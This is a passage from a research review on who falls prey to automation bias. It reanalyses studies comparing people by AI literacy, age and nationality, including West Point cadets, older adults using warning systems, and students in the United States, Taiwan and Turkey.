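Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, where students learn about AI. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The cadets' average knowledge score was 0.53, against 0.27 for the public.

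On the easier aircraft, members of the public switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 9.0% of trials, and cadets did so in 3.9%. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. They conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias but no more willing to accept correct advice.

The 45% is probably far too high. Kahn and colleagues describe an analysis of cases in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but they seem to have included cases in which it agreed as well. Each of the 702 people judged five easier aircraft, with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice on each, so about 1,560 trials should have included advice. The analysis has 1,592. If it includes every trial with advice, a person who was right at first, saw the AI agree and kept the same answer counts as having rejected right advice.

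The published counts allow a rough correction, assuming that half the advice was right:

| | General public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Moved from right to wrong, per wrong-advice trial | 18% | 8% |
| Moved from wrong to right, per right-advice trial | 10% | 11% |

On these figures, the cadets were better at resisting wrong advice and made no less use of right advice. They may even have made better use of it, since they probably had fewer wrong answers to correct. This is more favorable to the cadets than the result Kahn and colleagues report, because it suggests they were more discerning and not just more stubborn.

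It is much less clear that AI literacy was the reason. The cadets were better at identifying aircraft, getting 77% right in practice compared with 52% for the public. In an analysis that adjusted for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex, being a cadet still predicted fewer errors on wrong-advice trials (odds ratio 0.39). AI background did not predict these errors (odds ratio 1.07, 95% confidence interval roughly 0.85 to 1.35, apparently per standard deviation). The analysis assumed a straight-line relationship, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the earlier survey.

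Many other differences between the groups could explain the result. The cadets volunteered for a small amount of course credit and took the survey in 2025, while the public took it in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove training caused the difference.

### Low literacy and greater receptivity

Most people expect those who know more about AI to want to use it more. When Tully, Longoni and Appel asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, all 36 chose customers with higher AI literacy. Tully and colleagues then found the opposite pattern in a series of studies. Their outcome was receptivity, or how inclined people are to use AI, and they measured it in several ways. The published test statistics imply the following shares of variance explained by literacy scores:

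| Participants | Measure of receptivity | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 234 students | Willingness to use AI for written assignments | 5% |
| 401 online workers | Reported use in the past six months | 8% |
| 1,006 US adults | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks | 10% |
| 1,000 online participants | General readiness to adopt AI | under 1% |
| 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human on 26 tasks | 4% |

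In every row, people with lower scores were more receptive. Tully and colleagues attribute this to a sense of magic. If someone doesn't know how a program can write a love poem without having feelings, they may find the poem awe-inspiring and want to use the program. People with lower scores agreed more with statements like "AI seems like wizardry". They also rated AI as less capable and feared it more, so their enthusiasm does not seem to come from believing that it works better.

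In a further study, people with lower scores were again more receptive to AI for tasks that seem to require human qualities, but the pattern reversed for other tasks. Because the difference changes direction with the task, it is a poor basis for calling anyone generally prone to rely on AI.

Careless answering may also account for part of the relationship. In the study of past use, answers averaged about 1.8 on a five-point scale. Someone who clicked at random would average 3, so they would look like a heavy user, and they would also do badly on the literacy test. Carelessness is unlikely to explain everything, though, because Tully and colleagues screened out some inattentive participants, and the result for students was significant with or without those who failed an attention check.

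Even if the relationship is real, these studies don't show that receptive people make more errors, because no participant received advice that they could wrongly accept. A student who would let a chatbot draft an essay might check its output more carefully than a student who rarely uses one. The studies bear on who consults AI, which is only the first step toward a commission error. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) reasonably warns that stressing the "magic" of AI in marketing may lead consumers to overestimate its capabilities, but the participants with low literacy in these studies rated those capabilities lower than others did.

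### Who checks a chatbot's answers

Yazan and colleagues asked 199 participants six factual multiple-choice questions, such as which country has the largest forested area per capita. A chatbot showed correct answers to three questions and deliberately wrong answers to the other three. Participants could check the answers by searching the web or asking another AI, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

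Checking depended mostly on the person. Eighty-two people visited a website other than an AI tool for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. The questions accounted for hardly any of the variation. This is some of the clearest evidence that people differ consistently in how they use an aid, at least within one session.

Self-rated literacy did not predict who checked, while trust in chatbots did so strongly. The coefficients that Yazan and colleagues report correspond to these odds ratios per standard deviation:

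| Outcome | Self-rated literacy | Trust in chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting a website other than an AI tool | 1.79 (not significant) | 0.07 |
| Agreeing with the chatbot when it was right | 0.86 (not significant) | 1.72 |
| Agreeing with the chatbot when it was wrong | 0.86 (not significant) | 2.03 |
| Answering correctly when the chatbot was wrong | 1.51 | 0.69 |

Trust increased agreement with both the chatbot's right and wrong answers, so it mainly affected how often people accepted its answers. People who rated themselves as more AI-literate got more questions right when the chatbot was wrong (*p* = .012), but they were not significantly less likely to agree with its wrong answer. Each question had four options, so rejecting the chatbot's wrong answer still left two other wrong ones. Literacy may have helped people find the right answer once they had doubts, without making them more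 likely to doubt. Yazan and colleagues similarly suggest that literacy affects how people evaluate what they find, not whether they look.

The analysis may also hide some of the benefit of AI literacy because it adjusted for how difficult people thought each question was for the chatbot. If AI-literate people are better at recognising the questions that chatbots get wrong, this adjustment would remove that advantage from the results.

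Participants rated their trust and their literacy after the six questions, so the chatbot's mistakes may have affected both ratings, although Yazan and colleagues present trust as something participants already had before the study. Most people who began the survey left when they learned that they had to install the extension, and those who remained may have been less worried about technology than the average user.

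### Training physicians and medical students

Surveys cannot show what teaching would do, since people who already know about AI differ from others in many ways. Qazi, Ali and colleagues planned a randomised trial of automation bias in physicians using ChatGPT-4o (*Trust or Verify?*, 2025) and reported it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the physicians had received training in AI, and they could choose whether to use the model's recommendations. Those randomly assigned to recommendations containing errors made less accurate diagnoses than those given error-free ones.

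Training does not make physicians immune to wrong advice, even when using it is optional. But the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether training reduced the harm. Like Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, the comparison also cannot separate the harm of wrong advice from the missing benefit of correct advice.

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on the capabilities and limitations of AI and then worked through a diagnosis with a chatbot. Because the exercise combined the lecture and the diagnosis, it teaches students about automation bias more than it tests whether the lecture reduces it.

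Neither project assigned the training itself at random. A proper test would give half the participants a lesson on AI and the other half an unrelated lesson. Both halves would then judge the same cases, some with correct advice, some with wrong advice and some with none.

### Better judgment or less acceptance

Such a trial would also have to report responses to right and wrong advice separately, because a lesson can reduce commission errors without making people better at telling right advice from wrong.

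Suppose people behave like Reviewer A in the payment-fraud example, following an aid's advice 90% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. The aid is right in 80 of 100 cases. One lesson warns them that AI makes mistakes, and another teaches them which mistakes this aid tends to make.

| | No lesson | General warning | Lesson on specific errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 90% | 80% | 88% |
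| Wrong advice followed | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Discrimination | 30 points | 30 points | 48 points |
| Correct answers per 100 cases | 80 | 74 | 82 |

After both lessons, people reject more of the wrong advice. After the general warning, however, they also reject more of the right advice, so they get six fewer cases right than before. A researcher who looked only at responses to wrong advice would miss this drop.

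Changing how AI advice is presented can make people follow more of it without making them much better at telling right advice from wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the experiment on AI advice about listings from the German market, compared several ways of presenting the advice. Participants followed 67.8% of right advice and 56.2% of wrong advice with one version, and 77.4% and 64.6% with another. Acceptance was about nine points higher with the second version, but the gap between the rates for right and wrong advice was almost the same (12 and 13 points).

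There is little evidence that more AI-literate people are better at telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice. The evidence comes mainly from Horowitz and Kahn's supplementary analysis and from Yazan and colleagues' study, in which more literate participants were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. Those participants' agreement with the chatbot does not show better discrimination, because the odds ratio for literacy was 0.86 whether the chatbot was right or wrong. The cadets seemed more discerning than the public, but their measured AI background did not explain the difference.

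The evidence that literacy lowers acceptance is not much stronger. Tully and colleagues report results suggesting that people who know more about AI are often less eager to use it, but did not test whether people accepted particular answers. In Horowitz and Kahn's main analysis, more exposure was associated with more switching for most people in the sample. Literacy seems more clearly related to people's willingness to use AI than to their ability to tell when it is wrong, so a high literacy score is not a reliable sign of resistance to automation bias.

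General knowledge of AI probably does little to help people tell right answers from wrong ones, because knowing that chatbots invent facts is a reason to doubt all their answers but doesn't show which are false. Knowledge of the subject does help, and it is probably why the advanced radiology residents rejected misleading estimates of cancer risk. Knowledge of a particular system's weaknesses might help too. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot answered the forest question with French Guiana, which was wrong because it is a territory of France and not a country. Someone who had learned that chatbots often overlook one of the conditions in a question would know to check the answer against each of them.

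## Comparisons of younger and older adults

Researchers have expected older adults to rely on automated aids both too much and too little. In *Anthropomorphic Interfaces on Automation Trust, Dependence, and Performance*, Pak (2015) notes that some studies find older users trust automation too much and others find they trust it too little. Researchers disagree partly because some ask older people what they think of automation and others record how they use it.

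### Why age could raise or lower reliance

Older adults might be expected to over-rely on automation because some relevant abilities tend to decline with age. They generally process information more slowly than younger adults and find it harder to divide their attention, so checking an aid takes them more effort. *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* adds weaker working memory, which could make it harder to recognise an aid's error, keep track of how often it has failed, and think of an alternative once something has gone wrong.

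The opposite prediction is that older adults will be warier of new technology because they have less experience of it. The same paper cites surveys in which older adults had more negative opinions of self-driving cars than younger adults did. In *Measuring Cognitive Workload in Automated Knowledge Work Environments*, younger and older adults performed similarly, but younger adults had a more favourable opinion of automation.

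Pak, McLaughlin and colleagues (2016), in *The effect of individual differences in working memory in older adults*, tested the memory explanation. Older adults with greater working memory capacity did better than others when the automation was right. When it was wrong, everyone did poorly, which may be why memory made no difference. In the thesis on pairing enemy and friendly units, Leidheiser, a co-author of the 2016 paper, also compared older adults with students and found no significant difference in complacency.

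### Adjusting to a warning system's errors

In *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, Sanchez (2006) tracked how younger and older adults changed their behaviour as an aid made mistakes. Sixty students aged 18 to 24 and 60 people aged 65 to 75 operated a simulated farm vehicle for an hour. They used the arrow keys to keep a drifting square inside a box, while an automated system warned them of deer ahead. Holding down the space bar let them look outside but disabled the arrow keys.

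The hour consisted of 240 periods of 15 seconds, and the system was right in 229 of them. Ten of its 11 errors were failures to announce a deer for half of the participants and false alarms for the other half. Sanchez either spread the errors over the whole hour or confined them to the first or last 30 minutes.

Older adults looked outside to check more of the alarms than younger adults did. Age accounted for 9% of the variance in this checking, after excluding variance due to the other experimental conditions. Between alarms, the two age groups looked outside about equally often overall. But older adults made more mistakes in avoiding deer, and age accounted for 21% of the variance in these mistakes, calculated in the same way. They took evasive action more often when there was no deer, and they overlooked more deer when the system tended to miss them.

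Older adults checked more than younger adults but also overlooked more, because they often checked at the wrong times. The table covers participants whose system mostly missed deer, with ten people in each group. Its figures are approximate, taken from the midpoints of trend lines that Sanchez fitted to the data.

| When the system made its errors | Alarms checked in the last half-hour, younger | Alarms checked in the last half-hour, older | Quiet periods checked while errors were occurring, younger | Quiet periods checked while errors were occurring, older |
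|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout the hour | 35% | 96% | 70% | 72% |
| First half only | 43% | 85% | 81% | 45% |
| Second half only | 45% | 32% | 47% | 38% |

Almost all of this system's alarms were genuine, so participants had to look outside during the quiet periods to catch its errors. When the errors were spread over the hour, the students gradually stopped checking the alarms, while the older adults kept checking nearly all of them. When the errors came in the first half, older adults looked outside in far fewer of the quiet periods when they might have found an unannounced deer. Sanchez reports only two cases in which someone looked outside and still missed a deer, so nearly all the missed deer were ones people hadn't looked for.

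However, older adults who had half an hour of perfect operation before the first error later accepted the alarms at least as readily as the students did. Sanchez concluded that older adults take longer to learn an aid's tendencies but are not averse to automation in general. The older participants may instead have checked out of caution or because an alarm is hard to ignore. Each group had ten people, too few to determine which explanation is right.

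Older adults checked more alarms than younger adults, but they also reported more trust in the system (age explained 14% of the variance) and gave higher estimates of its accuracy (4%). Most participants underestimated its accuracy, so the older adults' estimates were probably closer to the truth. This age difference disappeared when the errors came in the second half, shortly before participants answered the questions.

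Older adults also estimated that the system was more accurate when its errors came early than when they were recent, while timing did not affect the students' estimates. This suggests that older adults' opinion of an aid recovers after a period without errors. But older adults whose system had made no errors in the last half-hour still checked about 85% of its alarms, so their behaviour had not recovered as much. Sanchez asked about trust only at the end, so the evidence for recovery comes from comparing different people.

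Earlier experiments that Sanchez reviews also found that older adults notice changes in accuracy. In one, by Sanchez, Fisk and Rogers, older adults trusted an aid less when it was right 60% of the time than when it was right 80%, while younger adults' trust ratings did not differ. The older adults also did worse on a second, manual task when the aid was less accurate. A less accurate aid needs more checking, which leaves less time for other work.

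In another experiment, McCarley and colleagues gave people an aid for detecting items in luggage. With it, younger adults became better at telling which bags contained a target, but older adults did not, although both groups thought the aid equally accurate. Some older adults may therefore misuse or ignore an aid even when they judge its accuracy about as well as younger people do.

### Trust in an aid with a human face

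Pak, Fink and colleagues (2012), in *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance*, tested the kind of advice people might look for at home. They asked 45 students aged 18 to 26 and 45 people aged 64 to 83, none of whom had diabetes, to answer 30 questions about managing the disease, each with four possible answers. A third of each age group worked without an aid, and the rest saw suggestions from a simulated smartphone app, illustrated with either a picture of gears or a photograph of a smiling young doctor. The app's first seven suggestions were right, but ten of the later ones were wrong. Participants learned the right answer after each question.

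Pak and colleagues scored dependence from 1 to 4. Agreeing with the suggestion immediately scored 4, and agreeing after looking at the other options scored 3. Disagreeing scored 2 if participants had looked at the other options first and 1 if they had not.

| | Younger, gears | Younger, doctor | Older, gears | Older, doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 62% | 65% | 63% | 66% |
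| Stated trust (1–7) | 4.5 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Dependence (1–4) | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

The doctor's photograph raised students' stated trust but not older adults'. But it raised dependence in both groups, and their dependence did not differ significantly. A researcher with only the trust ratings would have concluded that the photograph had no influence on older adults. Across all participants, stated trust and dependence correlated at .35, so one explained 12% of the variance in the other.

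Pak and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ho, Wheatley and Scialfa (2005), in which older adults trusted a medical decision aid more than younger adults did. Greater trust might lead to more commission errors, but trust ratings don't measure those errors. The dependence scores in the diabetes experiment don't separate them out either, because the scores include agreement with both right and wrong suggestions.

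The experiment was also a weak test of whether slower thinking increases reliance, because older adults had four minutes per question and students had two. Without an aid, older adults took an average of 89 seconds and students 40, so a two-minute limit would have put much more pressure on older adults than on students. Looking at the other options carried a 30-second penalty, which was a quarter of a student's time but an eighth of an older adult's. The longer limit made the questions fairer, but it removed some of the time pressure that might have led older adults to accept advice unchecked.

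### Age or generation

People in their seventies grew up at a different time from people in their twenties, often had different schooling, and first used computers later in life. Researchers call the effect of belonging to a particular generation a cohort effect. An experiment that compares two age groups in the same year cannot separate cohort effects from the effects of growing older.

The older adults in Sanchez's experiment were born mostly in the 1930s. People who are 73 in 2026 were born in about 1953 and were around 40 when the web began to spread. They may respond to automation differently from people who were the same age in 2006, even if ageing affects memory and attention in the same way in both groups. Pak and colleagues note that 52% of American adults under 30 owned a smartphone in 2011, compared with 11% of those over 65, but they did not ask their participants about experience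 with smartphones. Their results may therefore partly reflect older adults' unfamiliarity with smartphone apps at the time, and are a weak basis for predicting how older adults now use chatbots for health advice.

To separate the effects of age from those of generation, researchers would need to follow the same people for many years or repeat an experiment later with new people of the same age. Results from repeated experiments are hard to compare because the aids also change. If 70-year-olds in 2036 relied on a chatbot more than 70-year-olds do now, the reason might be that the chatbot had become more accurate.

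Recruitment methods add further differences. Both experiments compared students taking part for course credit with paid volunteers from the community. Sanchez screened the older volunteers for good health, and Pak and colleagues' participants all had more than five years' experience with computers. Older people who are ill or have never used a computer might rely on an aid much more, or refuse to use it at all. Sanchez's older adults also had larger vocabularies than the students but did worse on tests of memory span and processing speed.

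Another comparison in Sanchez's dissertation shows that an effect of experience could be mistaken for an effect of age. Twenty people aged 19 to 29 who had operated farm vehicles did the same task, with the errors spread over the hour. Like the older adults, they checked more alarms than the students without farming experience. When the system mostly missed deer, most of these young farmers were still checking its alarms at the end. Sanchez suggests that they expected farm equipment to work properly and took any error as a sign of permanent damage, or that they were more aware of the consequences of a collision.

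### When relying more is the better choice

Even if older adults accept more advice, they may be right to do so if the aid is more accurate than they are. Researchers can check this by comparing people's unaided accuracy with the aid's accuracy.

In the diabetes experiment, older adults without the app got 54% of the questions right and students got 49%, while the app was right 67% of the time. Both groups therefore had reason to rely on the app, and the students had slightly more because they were less accurate on their own. Participants who used the app scored between 62% and 66%, so on average they would have done a little better by always agreeing with it.

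Following an aid's advice can help one person and harm another. Suppose an older adult and a younger adult answer two-choice questions with an aid that is right 70% of the time. Without it, the older adult is right 55% of the time and the younger adult 75%. Their errors are unrelated to the aid's, and neither can tell its good advice from its bad.

| Final answers right | Older adult (55% unaided) | Younger adult (75% unaided) |
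|---|---|---|
| Accepts half of the advice that contradicts their own answer | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Accepts 90% of the advice that contradicts their own answer | 68.5% | 70.5% |

Suppose an older adult does better by accepting 90% of the advice that contradicts their own answers, and a younger adult does better by accepting half. If both did so, an experimenter who looked only at trials with wrong advice would find that the older adult gave up 90% of their right answers and the younger adult 50%. The older adult would look much more prone to automation bias, even though they would have made more mistakes by accepting less advice.

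When people have several tasks, it also matters how much checking the automation disrupts their other work. In Sanchez's simulation, participants lost one acre of crops for each deer they overlooked and another for every 15 seconds in total that the square spent at the edge of its box. If the system missed ten deer, a participant could save ten acres by looking outside in all of the roughly 190 quiet periods. But if each look left the square at the edge for an extra 0.8 seconds, the participant would also lose about ten acres. The older adults were much worse at controlling the square, and age accounted for 37% of the variance in acres lost this way. Some of them may therefore have been right to rely on the system in the quiet periods instead of looking outside, although Sanchez did not measure how many acres they lost by each look.

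Age is at best an indirect guide to whether someone should defer to an aid. Among people who answered the diabetes questions without the app, the standard deviation of accuracy was 15 percentage points for older adults and 8 for students. With 30 questions, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 9 points, so the older adults probably differed in how well they could answer, and some may have been as accurate as the app. An employer could instead measure each person's unaided accuracy, which would also avoid the legal risk of screening by age.

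## Comparisons between countries and cultures

Culture is only one possible reason why people in one country might accept more automated advice than people in another. People in the first country may be richer or have more experience with computers, or translation may have changed the meaning of the questionnaire. The difference is cultural if it comes from norms that people in a society share, such as deferring to authority or avoiding uncertainty, and would remain if wealth, experience and wording were the same.

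Researchers often describe such norms using dimensions proposed by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. Three of them lead to predictions about automation:

- Power distance is how far people accept that power is unequal. People who defer to superiors might also treat an aid as an authority.
- Individualism is how far people look after themselves and their close family rather than a wider group. Self-reliant people might prefer their own judgement to an aid's.
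- Uncertainty avoidance is how threatened people feel by unclear situations. Such people might welcome an aid's clear instructions, or they might reject an aid that is sometimes wrong.

The last prediction could go either way, so almost any result would seem to fit it.

### Students in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey

In *The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation* (2018), Chien, Lewis and colleagues tested 120 university students in each of three countries. They chose the United States to represent "dignity" cultures, where people are said to trust others until they have a reason not to. They chose Taiwan for "face" cultures, where a person's worth depends on their place in a stable hierarchy, and Turkey for "honour" cultures, where people guard their reputation and are slow to trust. They expected Americans to start with the most trust and check the aid least, and Taiwanese students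 to keep relying on an unreliable aid.

The students first rated their general trust in decision aids on nine items in their own language, such as "Using a decision aid helps me accomplish tasks with lower risk". They then supervised five simulated drones in two ten-minute sessions. When a drone reached its destination, an aid searched the picture for a target. It showed a red box for a high-confidence detection, a yellow box for a less certain one, and a green border if a target was unlikely. Red and green signals were right 80% of the time. Yellow ones were right 80% of the time for some students and 20% for others. Students could wait three seconds for a sharper picture before deciding whether to attack, and they learned afterwards whether they had been right.

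| | United States | Taiwan | Turkey | Variance explained by country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General trust before the task (1–5) | 3.69 | 3.48 | 3.26 | 8% |
| Decisions that were correct | 82% | 80% | 76% | 6% |
| Decisions for which students checked the sharper picture | 48% | 51% | 42% | 2% |

The last column is calculated from the published test statistics. For the two measures of behaviour, it leaves out variance due to the other experimental conditions.

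Americans did report the most trust. The Turkish students reported the least, but they also checked the least, which is the opposite of what the theory predicted for an honour culture. Overall, students in the three countries agreed with the red and yellow signals about equally often, but the Turkish students agreed with fewer of the correct ones and rejected fewer false alarms than the Americans did. Their lower reported trust therefore did not make them harder to mislead than the Americans.

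Chien and colleagues also looked at the first decision students made after the aid had failed them. They reported how often students followed the aid and how often this led to an error. Together with their other figures, these give a rough estimate of how students responded to right and wrong advice:

| First decision after an error by the aid | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
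| Followed the aid | 56% | 65% | 62% |
| Followed the aid and was wrong | 33% | 34% | 45% |
| Wrong advice followed (estimate) | 52% | 59% | 67% |
| Right advice followed (estimate) | 68% | 74% | 53% |

On these estimates, Taiwanese students accepted both right and wrong advice more often than American students did. The two groups were equally good at telling right advice from wrong, each accepting right advice about 15 percentage points more often. The Turkish students followed wrong advice more often than right advice. But the same figures imply that the aid was wrong on about 60% of these decisions, although it was designed to be wrong on between 20% and 40%. Chien and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, so the estimates may be unreliable.

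The statistical tests of behaviour also appear to treat the 720 sessions as if they came from 720 different people, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. The difference in the second row of the table would probably remain significant even after the strictest correction.

It is much less clear whether culture caused the difference. The Turkish students used a computer for about 18 hours a week, compared with 25 for the Americans and 31 for the Taiwanese. The American students came from information science, and the others from business. Only one university represented each country. Nobody did the target task without the aid, so the Turkish students may simply have been less practised at finding small objects on a screen.

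### Accepting a route without seeing the reason

The same 360 students also had to keep the drones from colliding, with help from an automated planner that offered to reroute a drone (Chien et al., *Influence of Culture, Transparency, Trust, and Degree of Automation on Automation Use*, 2020). Some students saw the predicted collision marked on the map. Others saw only a button to accept a new route, without seeing the route or the reason for it.

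Students who could not see the reason for a recommended route accepted an average of 11.25 routes in Taiwan and 5.47 in the other two countries. When the map marked the collision, the averages were much closer, at 14.67 and 13.18. Chien and colleagues had predicted that Taiwanese students would accept unexplained recommendations because the source was authoritative, and the researchers call this result automation bias.

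The Taiwanese students' behavior is better described as a higher acceptance rate. The planner's routes always avoided the collision, and the system that detected collisions was right 90% of the time. Accepting every route would have prevented all damage from collisions between drones but added a few unnecessary detours. The American and Turkish students therefore relied on the planner too little, and the Taiwanese students were closer to the best policy. The paper does not report separately how often students accepted a detour after a false alert, which would have tested for automation bias.

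Trust seemed to matter most in Turkey and least in Taiwan. Among students who could not see the reason, the correlation between trust and the number of routes accepted was .44 in Turkey, .27 in the United States and .17 in Taiwan (20%, 8% and 3% of the variance). But each correlation comes from only 30 students, with their two sessions counted separately. The 95% confidence intervals for Turkey (about .10 to .69) and Taiwan (−.20 to .50) overlap so much that the true correlations could be the same.

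### Chatbots in different countries and languages

More recent studies cover more countries, but most don't measure whether people accept wrong answers. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 3,500 people in ten countries chatted with a bot in their own language. In the first of two experiments, people in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated the bot as more humanlike (3.98 out of 5) than people in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea did (3.29).

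Culture does not explain this split especially well. The second group is the four richest countries in the sample and includes both Japan and the United States, although the researchers had suggested that Japanese traditions of attributing spirit to objects might make people there more inclined to see AI as humanlike. A country's cultural distance from the United States correlated at .52 with how humanlike people found the bot, but with only ten countries this was not significant (*p* = .127).

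In the second experiment, with 2,400 people in six countries, the researchers varied how humanlike the bot was and measured trust with a questionnaire and a game played for real money. A more humanlike bot did not raise trust everywhere, and they report that its effects varied between countries. Participants chatted about everyday topics, so the experiment did not test who would accept a wrong answer.

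The same person's reliance on AI can vary with the language they are using. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave hard geography questions to 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese, both in that language and in English. Participants saw only the opening of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. When the opening sounded certain, they relied on it 79% of the time in Japanese, 66% in English, 62% in German and 55% in French.

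Bilingual participants relied on answers that opened with hesitant phrases more in Japanese than in English. Phrases like "I think" are so common in Japanese that they convey less doubt. Because the same people behaved differently in their two languages, each person's fixed level of trust cannot explain the difference.

Rathi and colleagues then estimated how often people would rely on a confident wrong answer. They multiplied the rate at which participants relied on confident openings by the share of a model's confident answers that were wrong on a separate set of test questions. For GPT-4o, the estimate was 11.7% in Japanese (78.9% × 14.9%) and 7.5% in English. The calculation assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often. That may be reasonable when people know nothing about the question, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, but participants never saw an answer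 they could have recognised as wrong.

Two studies of AI-assisted writing measured how much of the AI's text people used. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026), Japanese participants kept more of a draft written in an indirect style suited to Japanese conventions (a score of 0.904 out of 1) than of a more direct draft (0.869). Americans kept about the same amount of both (0.937 and 0.945). *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) compared Indian and American participants, and found that people relied less on an AI after reading about the values it supposedly held. In two conditions, Americans accepted slightly more of its suggestions but relied on it less overall, because they also wrote more themselves. Neither result is evidence of automation bias, because keeping a well-phrased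 sentence is not an error.

*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) provides even less direct evidence about behaviour, because its 839 participants in the United States, Germany, Australia and China chose between pairs of imaginary AI systems with different traits. The Chinese participants also came from a different recruitment platform, which could itself produce differences between countries.

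### National averages and individuals

National averages are poor predictors for any one person, because people within a country usually differ from one another much more than the averages do. In Chien and colleagues' data, country explained 8% of the variance in general trust, and the other 92% was among students in the same country. The largest gap was between the American and Turkish students, but if scores in both groups follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen Turkish student would report more trust than a randomly chosen American about 30% of the time. Nationality would predict behaviour such as checking even less well, because country explained only 2% of the variance there.

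National scores can also be wrong about the people in a particular study. Hofstede's scores, which came from IBM employees surveyed between 1967 and 1973, rank Turkey highest of the three countries on power distance and the United States lowest on uncertainty avoidance. *Relation between Trust Attitudes Toward Automation, Hofstede's Cultural Dimensions, and Big Five Personality Traits* (Chien et al., 2016) measured these values in the students themselves and found that the Turkish students scored lowest on power distance and the Americans highest on uncertainty avoidance.

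Even values measured person by person predicted general trust only weakly. Across all 360 students, trust correlated at .19 with individualism, .18 with uncertainty avoidance and .08 with power distance, so none explained more than 4% of the variance. Agreeableness, a personality trait, had a similar correlation with trust (.21). Power distance, the value behind the idea that people defer to an aid as an authority, was related to trust only among the Turkish students, where it explained 4% of the variance.

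### Whether scores mean the same thing in different languages

Comparing countries' average scores on a translated questionnaire requires measurement invariance, which means that people with the same underlying attitude give the same answers whatever their language or country. For example, a translation might replace "satisfied" with a slightly stronger word, such as "delighted", in an item about the information an aid provides. Someone reading the translation might then answer 3, while someone who trusts aids equally but reads the original answers 4. If this happened across a whole sample, it would look like a national difference in trust.

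The trust scale that Chien and colleagues used has three groups of three items. The Americans and the Turkish students differed by 0.05 points on whether aids improve performance, 0.28 on when to use them, and 0.95 on the information they provide, so the last three items account for about three-quarters of the difference in overall trust. Chien and colleagues suggest that people in honour cultures have less faith in institutions and rules, and so in how a system works. The Turkish students may also have had different aids in mind, or the wording may have changed in translation.

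Chien and colleagues took translation seriously. They developed the scale with people from all three countries, starting from 110 items in 2014, and found that the same three groups of items fitted each country. But this doesn't justify comparing the countries' averages, because a translation could lower everyone's answer to one item by a point without changing the grouping. People who scored higher than others on that item would still tend to score higher on the related ones.

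### Differences in accepting wrong advice

Stated trust often differs between countries, but the main evidence that acceptance of wrong advice also differs comes from the target-finding task. The route-planning result cannot confirm this difference, because the same students did both tasks and the planner's routes were never wrong. Taiwanese students accepted the most routes, while Turkish students were the most likely to follow the target finder's wrong advice. If culture gave people a general tendency towards automation bias, the same group should have stood out on both tasks.

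Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country survey on identifying aircraft could provide a larger test if researchers compared countries on the trials in which participants received wrong advice. They would need to adjust for how well participants identified aircraft without advice, and for their experience with AI, before attributing any remaining difference to culture.

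## Why personal traits explain little of the variation

Most personal characteristics, like nationality, only weakly predict how people use an aid. Questionnaires and ability tests given before a task rarely explain more than about 10% of the differences in how people respond to an aid's errors. Traits may matter this little, or researchers may be measuring them, or their effects, too crudely to detect a larger influence.

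### Predicting trust and predicting errors

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, usually sort predictors into features of the person, the system and the surroundings. One meta-analysis of trust in automation combined 63 correlations from 16 studies. On average, system-related predictors correlated with trust at .41, explaining 17% of the variance, and human-related predictors at .16, explaining 3%. An earlier meta-analysis of trust in robots found that the robot's performance mattered most and found little evidence that human-related factors had an effect.

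The same meta-analysis of automation also combined 164 comparisons between groups, which make this contrast less clear. The average difference was 0.49 standard deviations for human-related factors and 0.53 for system-related ones, or about 6% and 7% of the variance if the groups were of equal size.

Experimenters also decide how much the systems differ. If they compare an aid that is right 60% of the time with one that is right 95% of the time, they will find a larger effect of accuracy than if they compare 80% with 85%. They cannot widen the range of their participants' personalities in the same way, so any comparison between the effects of personality and of the systems partly reflects how they designed the systems.

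A bigger limitation is that these meta-analyses measure trust, not errors. In *Trust in AI*, a talk on a meta-analysis by Kaplan and colleagues, Hancock (2021) explains that it included only studies with trust in AI as an outcome. He also calls rigorous research on the subject "threadbare". Newer meta-analyses are larger but use similar outcome measures. *From Tools to Agents* combines 287 effect sizes from over 119,000 people to study acceptance of AI. In *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026) combine 40 studies and find that trust and attitudes predict people's intention to use AI.

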